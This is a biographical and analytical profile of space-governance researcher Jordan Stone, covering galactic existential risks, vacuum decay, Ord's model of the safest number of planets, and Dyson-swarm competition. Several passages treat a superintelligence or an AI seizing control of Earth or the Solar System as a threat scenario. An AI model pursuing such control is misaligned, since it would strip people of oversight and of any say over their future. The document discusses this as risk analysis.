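# Jordan Stone on space settlement, space governance and advanced AI

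## Jordan Stone's background and route into space governance

Jordan Stone is an astrobiologist by training who writes about humanity's long-term future in space and, more recently, about how advanced AI could shape it. Most of Stone's writing is on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Stone's field is space governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that determine who may do what in space.

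Few people work on space governance, and Stone's early posts had a modest readership. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, posted in June 2025, drew more attention. It argued that spreading to other star systems could make total catastrophe more likely, and received 144 points in the forum's voting, compared with 26 for Stone's first introductory post on the subject, from 2023. Stone has since become a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy, and in 2026 began setting up a space governance organisation with the lawyer Chase Hamilton.

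### Training and early work

Stone took a first-class degree in zoology at Aberystwyth University and then a research master's in environmental geoscience at Newcastle University, finishing in 2021. The master's work led to a first-author paper in *Nature Communications* in August 2022 on how movements of the Earth's crust can produce oxidants (reactive chemicals) in hot underground habitats. According to Forethought's profile, Stone did doctoral research in astrobiology at Imperial College London before the visiting post.

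Stone took an early interest in Mars. Stone gave a conference talk in 2020 that presented terraforming the planet as "the ultimate ecological restoration project", and later drew technical diagrams for a company designing a Mars colony. Stone's later posts, by contrast, are wary of settlement.

Stone began policy work as a volunteer, joining the Space Generation Advisory Council (SGAC) in March 2022. SGAC represents students and young professionals in the space sector to the United Nations and is a permanent observer on the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. At SGAC, Stone worked on the use of space for climate action and later became partnerships coordinator of its project group on space safety and sustainability.

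### The 2023 posts

Stone posts on the EA Forum as JordanStone, and published a first substantial piece there, *Introduction to Space and Existential Risk*, on 23 September 2023. It surveys the ways the space sector is relevant to existential risks (x-risks), which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential.

Efforts to deal with asteroids have been successful. When Stone updated the post in October 2025, astronomers had found 877 of an estimated 909 asteroids wider than a kilometre. NASA has shown with its DART mission that a spacecraft can shift an asteroid's orbit. Space agencies from all the great powers meet in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) to prepare for a dangerous asteroid. Stone also pointed out that satellites can spot nuclear weapons tests and missile launches, which gives governments warning and makes false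 alarms less likely. But the US military already pays for that technology, so Stone saw more value in using its data to press for policy than in building more of it.

Stone was less sure about conflict between great powers. Stone's instinct was that politics on Earth decides what happens in space, and Stone gave the example of ExoMars, a European rover that was due to fly on a Russian rocket until Russia invaded Ukraine. Another view is that joint missions build trust. Stone thought the useful work lay in unanswered questions, such as how a country claims a site for a lunar base.

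In the post, Stone also argued briefly against the popular idea that a Mars colony would protect humanity this century. Stone's reasons were that AI could travel between worlds, a nuclear war could not make the Earth less habitable than Mars, an island is probably safer in a pandemic, and many cosmic dangers would hit both planets. Stone did expect a spacefaring civilisation to be hardier than an Earthbound one over the long term, "hopefully after some time for reflection". The phrase refers to the idea of a long reflection, a proposed period of moral deliberation before humanity takes irreversible steps such as interstellar settlement. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours discusses the idea in its *Space governance* profile and doubts that delay alone is enough, since private companies and rival states have reasons to hurry.

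On 15 November 2023 Stone published a more personal piece, *My Journey Towards Effective Altruism: Embracing Our Cosmic Responsibility*. Stone argued that searches for life elsewhere have found nothing, so life on Earth may be all there is, with no backup. The galaxy may hold billions of habitable planets and the universe has trillions of years left, so a great deal depends on what people do now. This is close to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, though Stone took care to identify with all of effective altruism and not only its longtermist wing. Stone then hoped for "a flourishing civilization that extends its reach across the galaxy", but nineteen months later was warning about that kind of expansion.

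### The list of cosmic threats

Stone's best-known early post is *An exhaustive list of cosmic threats*, from 4 December 2023. Stone rated the severity of each threat's worst case out of ten, where ten means the extinction of all intelligent life on Earth, and gave the percentage chance of an event that severe in the next hundred years. Stone took the probabilities from the scientific literature and converted them to the hundred-year scale.

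Stone also tried not to infer safety from a quiet past. Observers could only have evolved on a planet with a few billion years of fairly stable conditions, so its history will look calm to them however dangerous their surroundings are.

| Threat | Severity | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 4/10 | 1% |
| Super flares | 8/10 | 0.1–0.16% |
| Asteroid impacts | 10/10 | 0.02% |
| Rogue planets, stars and black holes | 10/10 | 0.002% |
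| Supernova explosions | 8/10 | 0.001% |
| Alien microbes | 7/10 | under 0.0001% |
| Vacuum decay | 10/10 | unknown |

Vacuum decay, in the last row, is the hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. The collapse would spread in a bubble growing at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The numbers are rough, and Stone said openly that the aim was to give a general sense of scale. In an early version of the post, Stone entered "unknown" for seven of the fifteen threats, and some of the other estimates are doubtful. A 0.02% chance of an asteroid impact per century means one every 500,000 years, which is about how often a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth. Most of those impacts would not kill everyone, so the figure looks too high for an event that scores ten for severity. It also seems not to account for the asteroids that astronomers have already found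 and tracked. When Stone adapted the list for LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Stone lowered the severity of solar flares from four to one and raised their probability from 1% to 10–20%.

Stone could draw on astrobiology when discussing alien microbes. A commenter asked why germs brought back from Mars scored only seven. Stone answered that a Martian microbe would have evolved to resist radiation, dryness and toxic salts. Those abilities would be useless on Earth, and the microbe would have to power them with food it was badly suited to digest. It scored seven because it might still wreck an ecosystem that people depend on. The commenter countered that introduced species sometimes spread uncontrollably where nothing has evolved to stop them. Another reader replied that successful invaders usually come from similar environments, and that elephants, for example, would do badly in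 Antarctica.

### Dangers that people would create

Almost everything on that early list comes from nature or from aliens. By October 2025 Stone had added two entries of a different kind, which brought the total to 17, leaving aside "honourable mentions" such as the heat death of the universe. One is interference with asteroid orbits: a mining company could nudge an asteroid towards the Earth by accident, or a state could do it on purpose, and no international framework governs the use of space resources. The other Stone called "alien generation". People who settle other planets would live under very different conditions and might drift away from the Earth in culture, religion and even biology. Signals would take too long for live conversation, and each side would struggle to judge whether the other was preparing for war. (Stone also noted in October 2025 that the post was no longer very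 exhaustive, having by then listed 100 threats elsewhere.)

The same turn shows in the project that Stone announced on 10 August 2024, on the long-term sustainability of space activities, within the SGAC project group. The reasoning was that most people who will ever live will probably live in space, while those who work on space sustainability look no further than this century. Stone's examples were all things that humans do:

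- contaminating Mars with spores that spoil later science
- mining the Moon until it has an atmosphere of dust
- broadcasting our location to anyone who might be listening
- expanding to other stars before there is a working system of government, after which messages take years to arrive

Stone also worried about lock-in, where some feature of the future becomes very hard to change. The first settlers of another world would write rules that might last, as the framers of the US constitution did. Much of the argument rests on this single example.

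Stone explained the project's method in *Future Space Generations*, an article for SGAC. The project's 17 members imagine a bad outcome in the far future, such as interplanetary war or runaway self-replicating probes, and then look for present conditions that make it more likely. One such condition is the lack of any agreement on how to claim a location in space.

In *Space Governance is not a cause area*, a post of 24 February 2025, Stone recounted how space governance had briefly been fashionable in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours published a profile of the subject, and new organisations appeared, among them the Center for Space Governance, a non-profit that set out to map the field. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded some of this work, collapsed, and many of the people involved moved to AI safety or other work. Stone proposed that effective altruists stop ranking space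 governance against problems like pandemics and treat it as a specialism, like international policy, that helps with many of them. Stone described the post as a draft and wrote, "I just keep changing my mind on them". When a commenter objected that the title undersold the post, Stone conceded the point.

Stone thought s-risks were the obvious problem for space governance to help with. These are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and nearly all of them depend on the room that space provides or get worse because of it. After Elon Musk presented SpaceX's roadmap for a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, Stone wrote a short post about the danger. Stone guessed that if thousands of advanced, independent colonies existed and digital minds could suffer, the chance that at least one colony would create trillions of suffering minds was close to 100%. Stone knew of no government that could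 prevent this over such distances, and suspected that the point of no return would come around the first self-sustaining Mars colony.

The June 2025 argument has the same structure but concerns destruction instead of suffering. Two of its main examples were already on the 2023 list: vacuum decay, as a remote hazard of physics, and self-replicating machines, as something aliens might have sent. In the 2025 argument, both are things that humanity's own descendants might set off.

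### AI, Forethought and the new organisation

AI was peripheral to Stone's work on space for some time. In November 2023 Stone shared a Reuters report that OpenAI's board had received a letter warning of a powerful AI. In January 2024 Stone listed seven possible projects in *JordanStone's Quick takes*, a page of short posts begun the year before. One was to study how SMPAG had succeeded with asteroids and pass the lessons to organisations working on AI safety.

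Stone's main arguments are in three later posts. The first is the 18 June 2025 post on interstellar travel. Across the other two, from November 2025 and February 2026, Stone set out a three-stage model of how advanced AI could let one actor take control of the Solar System's energy, and argued for working on space governance now. Advanced AI here means superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Stone has said that worry about galactic-scale disasters motivated many hours of work on the nearer danger of extreme power concentration in space.

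Forethought's Manifund funding page, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, listed "scoping out the potential for strategy and policy work in space governance" as a likely topic for 2026. Forethought also ran a six-month research sprint on the subject. As the sprint ended, Stone announced that a separate organisation would spin out of Forethought. The new organisation's co-founder, Chase Hamilton, is an attorney in Washington and a senior visiting scholar at Forethought who previously advised technology companies on space law and export controls at a global law firm.

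Stone did not name the organisation or give a launch date in the announcement, and was still looking for people to join. Its planned subjects include data centres in orbit, military activity beyond Earth orbit, and the use of AI to process space surveillance data. It will also work on viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's term for a state of society well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

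When a reader asked why the work no longer fitted inside Forethought, Stone mostly cited the difference in audience. Forethought's readers know AI and need space explained to them, while space lawyers and policymakers know space and need AI explained, and would also want to hear why they should care about people in the far future. Stone and Hamilton also want their own relationships with governments and space companies, and may start a fellowship programme.

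This is a change from 2023, when a reader commenting on the list of cosmic threats asked Stone whether the field needed any new organisations. "The short answer is not really", Stone replied, and recommended strengthening existing bodies so that they could grow into structures for governing space. The question was about natural hazards, for which bodies such as SMPAG already existed.

Stone expected Forethought to do less on space once the new organisation had left, but Forethought has continued to cover the subject. It released a podcast episode, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, on 10 November 2026.

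## Whether settling other star systems makes humanity safer

Many people who want humanity to settle space think of settlements as backups. If an asteroid or a nuclear war ruined the Earth, people elsewhere could carry on, and perhaps come back to rebuild. The EA Forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils* defends this view against the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that settling space would cut the risk of extinction by much. It mainly argues that some settlers would leave to get away from everybody else, and would cut off contact. If even a few of these hermit settlements survived, humanity could still have a long future.

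Stone partly agrees that settling other star systems makes humanity safer. In the June 2025 post on interstellar travel, Stone listed dangers that a civilisation escapes by leaving its home planet, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war. Spreading over several star systems also protects against supernovae and violent outbursts from a single star. But Stone saw no reason to hurry, since Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after most of these disasters. Stone wanted to make Earth safer before exporting "our fragile and unsustainable society" to harsher places.

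The disagreement is about what happens much later, when people have settled thousands or billions of star systems. In an earlier comment under *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Stone suggested that every new colony might make the extinction of all life more likely. If so, Stone wrote, "longtermism is pretty much bust", and people should either solve that problem or work on factory farming instead. Stone developed the comment into a full argument in the June post, and opened the LessWrong version by saying that people are "very wrong" to think space colonisation increases long-term security.

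### Threats that spread

The argument has three premises:

- Some threats could destroy a civilisation of any size, because they spread. Stone calls these galactic x-risks.
- Each settled star system would be an independent actor, and many of them could set off such a threat.
- Even a tiny chance per system adds up to near certainty over enough systems and enough time.

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a threat that spreads. In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Ours may be only a local low point (a "false vacuum"), with a deeper one beyond an energy barrier. *Destroying the universe*, a forum post on the physics, compares the decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Making the surface of a gas bubble takes energy, while filling its volume releases energy, so small bubbles dissolve again but those above a critical size keep growing. A large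 enough bubble of true vacuum would grow in the same way. It would arrive with almost no warning, and even a hermit settlement, which could ignore a dangerous message, would not be safe from it.

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might form when extreme pressure breaks protons and neutrons into quarks. It may be more stable than ordinary matter and convert whatever it touches. Colliding neutron stars might scatter droplets of it, and an advanced civilisation might make it. Stone thought such a civilisation could probably contain it, perhaps by pushing it away with gravitational waves, but might lose a great deal first.

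Self-replicating probes are spacecraft that mine material, build copies of themselves and move on. Someone could program them to attack any sign of technology. Stone took this example from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who calls the people who would release such probes "griefers" and points out that someone only has to release them once.

Stone expects distance to make star systems independent of each other. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, argued in a comment on Stone's post that a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizen, but a galaxy with no government is only as safe as its most reckless star system. On this view, the number of independently governed systems matters, but the number of people may not.

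### How small chances add up

If each of N star systems has the same chance p of ever triggering a galactic x-risk, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In November 2025 Stone gave the example of a billion systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance. On average, a thousand of them would trigger a catastrophe if they had the opportunity, and the chance that none would is about one in 10^434. To keep the chance of at least one catastrophe below 1%, each system's chance would have to be under one in 100 billion.

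The formula holds only if the systems are independent. A commenter, MichaelStJules, suspected that Stone was treating events as more independent than they are, and gave the example of a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. After a long run of heads, the coin probably has two heads, so the next toss is much less likely to land tails than a fair coin would be. Star systems share laws of physics in the same way. If vacuum decay is impossible, it is impossible everywhere, and a billion systems are no more likely to cause it than one. If there is a 60% chance that at least one galactic x-risk exists, the chance of such a catastrophe can't be more than 60%, however many systems people settle.

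Stone accepted the point about the coin, but replied that a galactic civilisation needs the two-headed coin and would struggle to tell it from one that lands on heads 99.9999999% of the time.

Stone also wrote that any event with a chance above zero becomes almost inevitable given enough time. This is true if the chance stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% this century and halves every century after that, the risks add up to 2%, and the civilisation has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

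Ord commented that indefinite survival requires cutting the risk by some constant fraction every century, and that this may take a permanent effort. Settlement makes the target much harder to reach. Ord thought reducing the risk to 1% per century might not be very difficult for one system. For 100 billion systems to pose the same total risk, each would have to reduce its own risk to 0.00000000001% per century.

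### Ord's model of the safest number of planets

Ord also offered a simple model that includes the benefit of backups. Each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation on all planets. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, so local disasters end humanity only if they hit every planet in the same century. For a small number of planets, n, the total risk per century is roughly 0.1^n + n/1,000,000.

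| Planets | Local disasters hit all of them | One planet destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

Humanity is safest on six planets and nearly as safe on seven. On 100,000 planets, it faces about as much risk as it did on one.

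Ord chose these inputs arbitrarily, but the safest number of planets depends little on them. If the danger to everyone were a million times smaller, the safest number would rise only from six to twelve, because each extra backup removes a tenth as much risk as the one before. The number of planets humanity could settle at a tolerable risk would change far more. With the smaller danger, even 100 billion planets would face a total risk of under 10% per century.

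More planets can hold more life, so the safest number to settle isn't necessarily the best. If the only remaining danger were one that threatened everyone, ten times as many planets would mean ten times as much life each century but, on average, a tenth as many centuries before extinction, so the expected total would be the same. Ord noted that in the worst case settling more systems might add no expected value. That would disappoint anyone who expects most of the future's value to come from the stars, but it wouldn't make a small civilisation better than a large one. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that it would also make preventing extinction now worth much less than longtermists usually suppose.

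### Whether the threats are real

With a billion systems settled, humanity's safety depends almost entirely on whether galactic x-risks exist. Stone gave best guesses for the probability that each of ten such risks is possible and the probability that it would end a galactic civilisation once started. The last column below shows the product of the two.

| Threat | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
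|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |

Stone gave each of the other five a 10% chance of being possible. They are the decay of subatomic particles, changes to the constants of physics, interactions with other universes, societal collapse or loss of value, and time travel. Stone thought the first four would certainly be fatal and time travel would have a 50% chance of being fatal.

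The figure for vacuum decay draws on a survey that Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. Stone had already shared the results in a forum post, *Vacuum Decay*. The team contacted 105 researchers and received 20 responses. On average, respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable, meaning that it could decay, at 45.6%. But the physicists' answers fell into three groups, at 0–10%, 50% and 70–95%, and many of those who answered 50% meant only that they had no idea.

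Stone and colleagues then asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, while five answered 90% or more. The paper gives an average of 18.8%, which looks too low, because those five high answers, with one of 50% and one of 10%, would bring the average to at least 25.5%.

In a comment on Stone's table, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the 50% was roughly the survey's figure for vacuum decay being possible at all, and that the chance that someone could cause it was much lower. Stone answered that the 50% was a personal estimate based on the survey, and that one respondent had been especially convincing, a physicist who argued that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden disagreed, saying that physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could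 build one because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. Finnveden seems right, because the laws of physics can permit a state that there is no way to reach.

*Destroying the universe* estimates a probability of about 90% that we live in a false vacuum and about 25% that a civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay. One way to trigger it would take less than a kilojoule of energy, but would require a great many Higgs bosons to converge on a tiny region in a precisely coordinated wave. No known method comes close to producing such a wave.

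Four of the sceptics in the survey reasoned that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, a natural event would already have done so. Cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than any particle accelerator can reach. But these collisions almost always involve just two particles, so they provide little evidence about an engineered collision of many.

Similarly, Stone claimed that if aliens exist there is no long-term future, since they too could trigger a galactic existential catastrophe. The commenter Joseph Chu replied that other civilisations have had billions of years to do this, yet we are still here. Stone answered that we could only find ourselves in a place where it hadn't happened. Chu agreed that this rules out a catastrophe nearby, but not peaceful aliens or a distant catastrophe that hasn't reached us yet. Our survival so far is therefore weak evidence for or against Stone's claim.

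Finnveden knew little about the more exotic physics, but thought 50% sounded high for time travel. Societal collapse also seemed to Finnveden to be in the wrong table, because a collapse in one place need not spread everywhere. Finnveden expected people to find solutions if interstellar settlement were clearly dangerous, for instance by sending AI monitors with the settlers. Stone agreed with most of the comment and hoped people would find solutions, but still worried that someone would launch a mission hastily and nobody could catch it later. This was one reason Stone had proposed banning interstellar travel until humanity knew how to govern a galaxy.

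### Attack, defence and escape

Three of the largest numbers in the table, those for self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, depend on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. In June 2025 Stone thought that space would be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking would take fewer resources than defending. Stone reasoned that a country takes centuries to build but nuclear weapons could destroy it within an hour. Stone also could not imagine any defence against a probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them. Stone knew this was a minority view and invited readers to argue against it.

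Finnveden argued that something very far away is hard to destroy because the attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, and the defender can move the target unpredictably. A reply to Stone's comment under *Space settlement and the time of perils* cited an estimate that, against targets that can react, lasers are effective only within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

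By November 2025 Stone had changed sides. Stone now estimated that conflict between developed star systems would favour the defender by about 1:5, and perhaps by as much as 1:20. At 1:5, an attacker using all the energy of its Dyson swarm (a vast number of solar collectors around a star) could be held off by a defender using a fifth of an equal swarm. Stone gave several reasons:

- A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the leading shots and give warning of the rest.
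- The defender has energy and materials close at hand, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.
- An attacker 100 light years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and must wait another century to learn whether a strike worked.
- Repairing damage is probably cheaper than causing it from another star.

Stone made an exception for new settlements, which might be easy to attack for their first 20 years or so. By February 2026 Stone also thought self-replicating probes might be easy to defend against, unless someone released them into uninhabited space and they had time to multiply. This fits the ratio, since a rogue system might defeat an equal neighbour only after quietly taking over more than five empty systems.

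The reversal removes much of the original case. Stone did not combine the table's ten rows into a single figure, so the estimates here are this report's own and assume the rows are independent. The chance that at least one threat is both possible and fatal is about 99.6%. Without self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, it is about 74%.

This remainder depends heavily on vacuum decay. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives about a 9% chance that the vacuum can decay and that technology can trigger it. Using 9% in place of Stone's 50% lowers the total to about 52%. Stone also said that a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be nearer 1% than 10%. Using that lower figure for particle decay, changed constants, other universes and time travel, and dropping societal collapse as Finnveden suggested, lowers the total further to about 26%. These totals also assume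 that the risks are independent, which is doubtful. Aliens or a superintelligence might use vacuum decay as a weapon, in which case adding their rows to the vacuum decay row counts the same danger twice.

In another comment on Stone's post, Jelle Donders raised the possibility that no disaster could catch every probe if they left in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, because they would separate at nearly twice that speed. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds close to that of light don't simply add. Two probes that each travel at 0.7 times the speed of light move apart at about 0.94 times that speed, so a signal or a disaster can still pass between them. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but perhaps only after 20 billion years.

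Donders then suggested that a civilisation might survive as a thin shell at the edge of the expansion, with everything behind it destroyed. A mathematical model in *Destroying the universe* supports this. If settlers travel fast enough, a bubble that starts behind them never catches up, so the outermost galaxies survive. Slower settlers lose almost everything. Stone replied to Donders that the simplest argument against spreading is that "we have no idea what we're doing".

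### The same argument for suffering

Strong defences do not help if the danger is suffering rather than destruction. In November 2025 Stone extended the earlier guess about s-risks in thousands of colonies to billions of star systems. He concluded that at least some would use a whole Dyson swarm to create digital minds living in torment. Nothing has to spread, so the objections about vacuum decay and probes don't apply. The argument depends on digital minds being able to suffer.

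Defence-dominance could even make it worse. Aviel Parrack pointed out in an August 2025 comment on Stone's post that if every system can hold off attackers, nobody can rescue the victims of cruelty in another system. Stone thought the most likely motive for deliberately triggering a galactic x-risk was a wish to end suffering on this scale. If so, each additional system that produces suffering might give someone more reason to destroy everything.

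The moral comparison is harder. A catastrophe that spreads destroys the whole civilisation, while a few terrible star systems out of a billion might be a very small part of an otherwise good future. Stone accepts that a strict utilitarian might tolerate those systems for the sake of the rest, but told Parrack that allowing such suffering would be wrong even if the expected value of the future were positive.

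### Stone's changing confidence

The June title sounded more certain than Stone was. Stone had first called the post "Galactic x-risks: Obstacles to accessing the cosmic Endowment", but changed the title after two days to highlight its main practical suggestion. In the comments, Stone said that "probably" meant just over 50%. This puzzled one reader, because Stone had also said the list was "extremely likely" to contain a real threat that could end a galactic civilisation. Stone later discussed the post with the economist Robin Hanson.

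In November 2025, Stone was about 60% sure that galactic existential risks are real and would become inevitable if star systems developed independently. Stone put the effective altruism community's figure at about 25%, and attributed the gap mainly to threats that nobody has thought of yet.

For the June post, Stone had tried to estimate the number of galactic x-risks by listing 100 cosmic threats to the Earth, as a stand-in for galactic ones, and counting the threats that scientists had discovered in each decade. The rate of discovery seemed to have peaked, which suggests that few remain undiscovered. Stone nevertheless assumed that the list of galactic x-risks was less than half complete, comparing a present-day student trying to list them all to an ancient Roman trying to foresee the dangers of AI. The comparison may be fair, but it supports being uncertain more than it supports any particular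 number. Threats to one planet are also a poor guide to threats that could destroy a galaxy.

By February 2026, Stone's confidence that galactic x-risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation ranged from 20% to 70% "depending on the day" (Stone 2026, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*). The work is a sequel and takes its name from a blog post by the writer known as Bentham's Bulldog. The name recalls Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which describes a world where some level of technology almost certainly leads to civilisation's devastation.

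Stone's four main worries were now vacuum decay, self-replicating spacecraft, faster-than-light travel and "memetic hazards", meaning ideas so contagious and harmful that they could bring down a civilisation. Strange matter was no longer among them; Stone had noted in November that it would spread very slowly.

Stone also gave more weight to the possibility that advanced civilisations will come to agree about morality, and called it one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. They would only have to agree not to do things that might destroy everyone, but nearly all of them would have to agree. If one in a million did not, that would be a thousand out of a billion systems.

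## How advanced AI could decide who controls the Solar System

Stone's fear of billions of independent star systems rests on the assumption that many separate groups reach the stars. One group might take control of humanity's future well before then. *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*, which Stone posted on the EA Forum on 30 November 2025, describes how this could happen.

Stone didn't try to describe a good galactic civilisation. That would mean solving very hard problems, such as what consciousness is, and Stone put humanity's chance of solving them all at 10–30%. But people with quite different ideals could share some intermediate goals, such as preventing anyone from seizing control while those problems are unsolved. A power grab could happen within 10 to 30 years, so preventing one doesn't require a policy that lasts a billion years.

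### The three stages

At each stage, a state, a company, a small group or an AI could gain enough resources to dominate everyone else. The prizes are:

1. Earth, through the most powerful superintelligence or through machines that build copies of themselves.
2. The Solar System, through a Dyson swarm around the Sun.
3. The galaxy, by reaching other star systems first.

The division follows the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Competition moves on to the next stage only if nobody wins the current one. Stone thinks space governance matters much less if humanity goes extinct, or if an AI or a few people take over the world.

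Stone guessed that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third a "rounding error". These weights make more sense as a rough guide to where effort could change the outcome than as probabilities of somebody winning. As probabilities, they would mean that if nobody wins on Earth, somebody is almost certain to win in the Solar System. Stone was less sure than that, and elsewhere in the post described several actors sharing the Sun and then competing for the galaxy as one of two main paths the future could take.

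To explain why the third stage matters so little, Stone imagined two actors in about 2040 who both want the galaxy. One sends a spacecraft to build a Dyson swarm at Alpha Centauri, while the other builds one around the Sun first. Without a swarm to power the launch, the first actor has to use either lasers based near Earth or rockets, which would struggle to make the trip in much less than 100 years. The second actor could block the lasers once it dominated the Solar System. If it blocked the beam meant to slow the spacecraft, the craft would fly past Alpha Centauri.

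In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) analysed such contests mathematically and also found that resources matter most. If each side can see what the other is doing, the richer side can send faster probes to all the same places and win everything. Leaving early gives little advantage over very long distances. On a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by one part in a billion. But the weaker side has some hope, because it could launch in secret, and because extra resources no longer make probes faster once both sides' probes have reached the highest speed they can survive.

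If several actors built swarms, Stone doubted that any one of them could reach the whole galaxy before the others. Stone was about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, partly because of galactic existential risks, so the third stage is mainly something to avoid.

### From asteroid mining to a Dyson swarm

The second stage starts when AI can run robots with little human help. The robots mine asteroids, refine the material and make solar collectors from it. The collectors power more mining, which provides material for more collectors. Since most of the swarm doesn't have to be launched from Earth, the first investment can be fairly small.

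Stone described a hypothetical scenario in which transformative AI arrives in 2030 and countries build bases on the Moon. Companies begin mining asteroids, and one or two come to dominate the industry. A dominant company starts making solar panels from its asteroids to power its own mines, about five years ahead of everyone else. Nobody can catch up, and the company ends up controlling the Sun's energy. Stone asked readers at which point this outcome became inevitable.

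Stone thought that construction could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when sufficiently capable AI arrives, and that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. The best-known plan, from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), takes its material from Mercury instead of asteroids. It begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that throw material into orbit, where other machines make it into collectors.

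Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, and that each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, machines would take Mercury completely apart in 31 years and 85 days. Stone says the swarm would take about 36 years to build, which would allow five more years for processing the last batch.

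For most of that time there is little to see. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would cover 42 million billion square kilometres, about 55 doublings from the first square kilometre. Over 36 years, that means one doubling roughly every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg say only that most of the mining happens in the last four years. Stone puts the share at 99%, which is about right for this rate of growth. Stone also says that when a swarm is 0.1% complete, at least 80% of the construction time has passed. This is also about right, because the swarm would have gone through 45 of the 55 doublings.

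Stone thought anyone building a swarm would probably leave Mercury alone, partly because of heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's power went into the planet as heat, its surface would reach about 97,000 K, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. The machines would reach their limit after about two decades, and the rest of the job would take decades or even millennia longer than planned.

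Asteroids are small and spread out, so they can lose heat more easily. Stone also said they contain more than enough material for a swarm, but that depends on the design. The asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass. If the collectors were half a millimetre thick, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and half the material were usable, the whole belt would provide about 0.7% of a full swarm, which would still be an enormous source of power. Building a full swarm from the belt would require much thinner collectors, or an orbit closer to the Sun, where a smaller area catches the same light.

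### How much energy 0.1% of a swarm would produce

Stone wrote that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so 0.1% of a swarm would catch about 3.8 × 10^23 watts of sunlight. The multiple depends on which measure of Earth's energy is used and how much of the sunlight counts as usable.

| Power counted from 0.1% of a swarm | Compared with | Multiple |
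|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight it catches | Humanity's energy use, about 18 terawatts | 21 billion |
| One third, after conversion losses | Humanity's energy use | 7 billion |
| A tenth of that third | Humanity's energy use | 700 million |
| All the sunlight it catches | Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 million |

So Stone's figure is consistent with using humanity's energy use as the baseline and applying both of Armstrong and Sandberg's deductions. The second deduction, which counts only the tenth of the power used to launch material from Mercury, seems out of place because the owner of a working swarm could use the other nine tenths for something else. Without it, the figure would be ten times larger.

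### What a head start is worth

According to Stone, this feedback would multiply the area of the first collectors by about 80 in four years and about 150 in five. If a company spent $500 million to start a swarm, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Stone added that building and launching that much equipment at once might be impossible.

The first mover might also be able to build for a while before anyone noticed. A company could say its collectors were powering an asteroid mine. Stone was only about 20% sure that anyone could hide a swarm this way, and thought they couldn't do so for long. Later, rivals could block each other's sunlight by building in front of each other's collectors. This would push everyone into orbits closer to the Sun, until the heat became too much for the collectors or too expensive to get rid of. Stone thought the actor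 with the best design might then win, which would make a stable division of the Sun's energy less likely.

The $40 billion figure assumes both swarms grow at the same rate. A rival whose machines copied themselves twice as fast could start four years late with the same $500 million and catch up after another four years. If AI is improving technology quickly, later machines may well have that kind of advantage.

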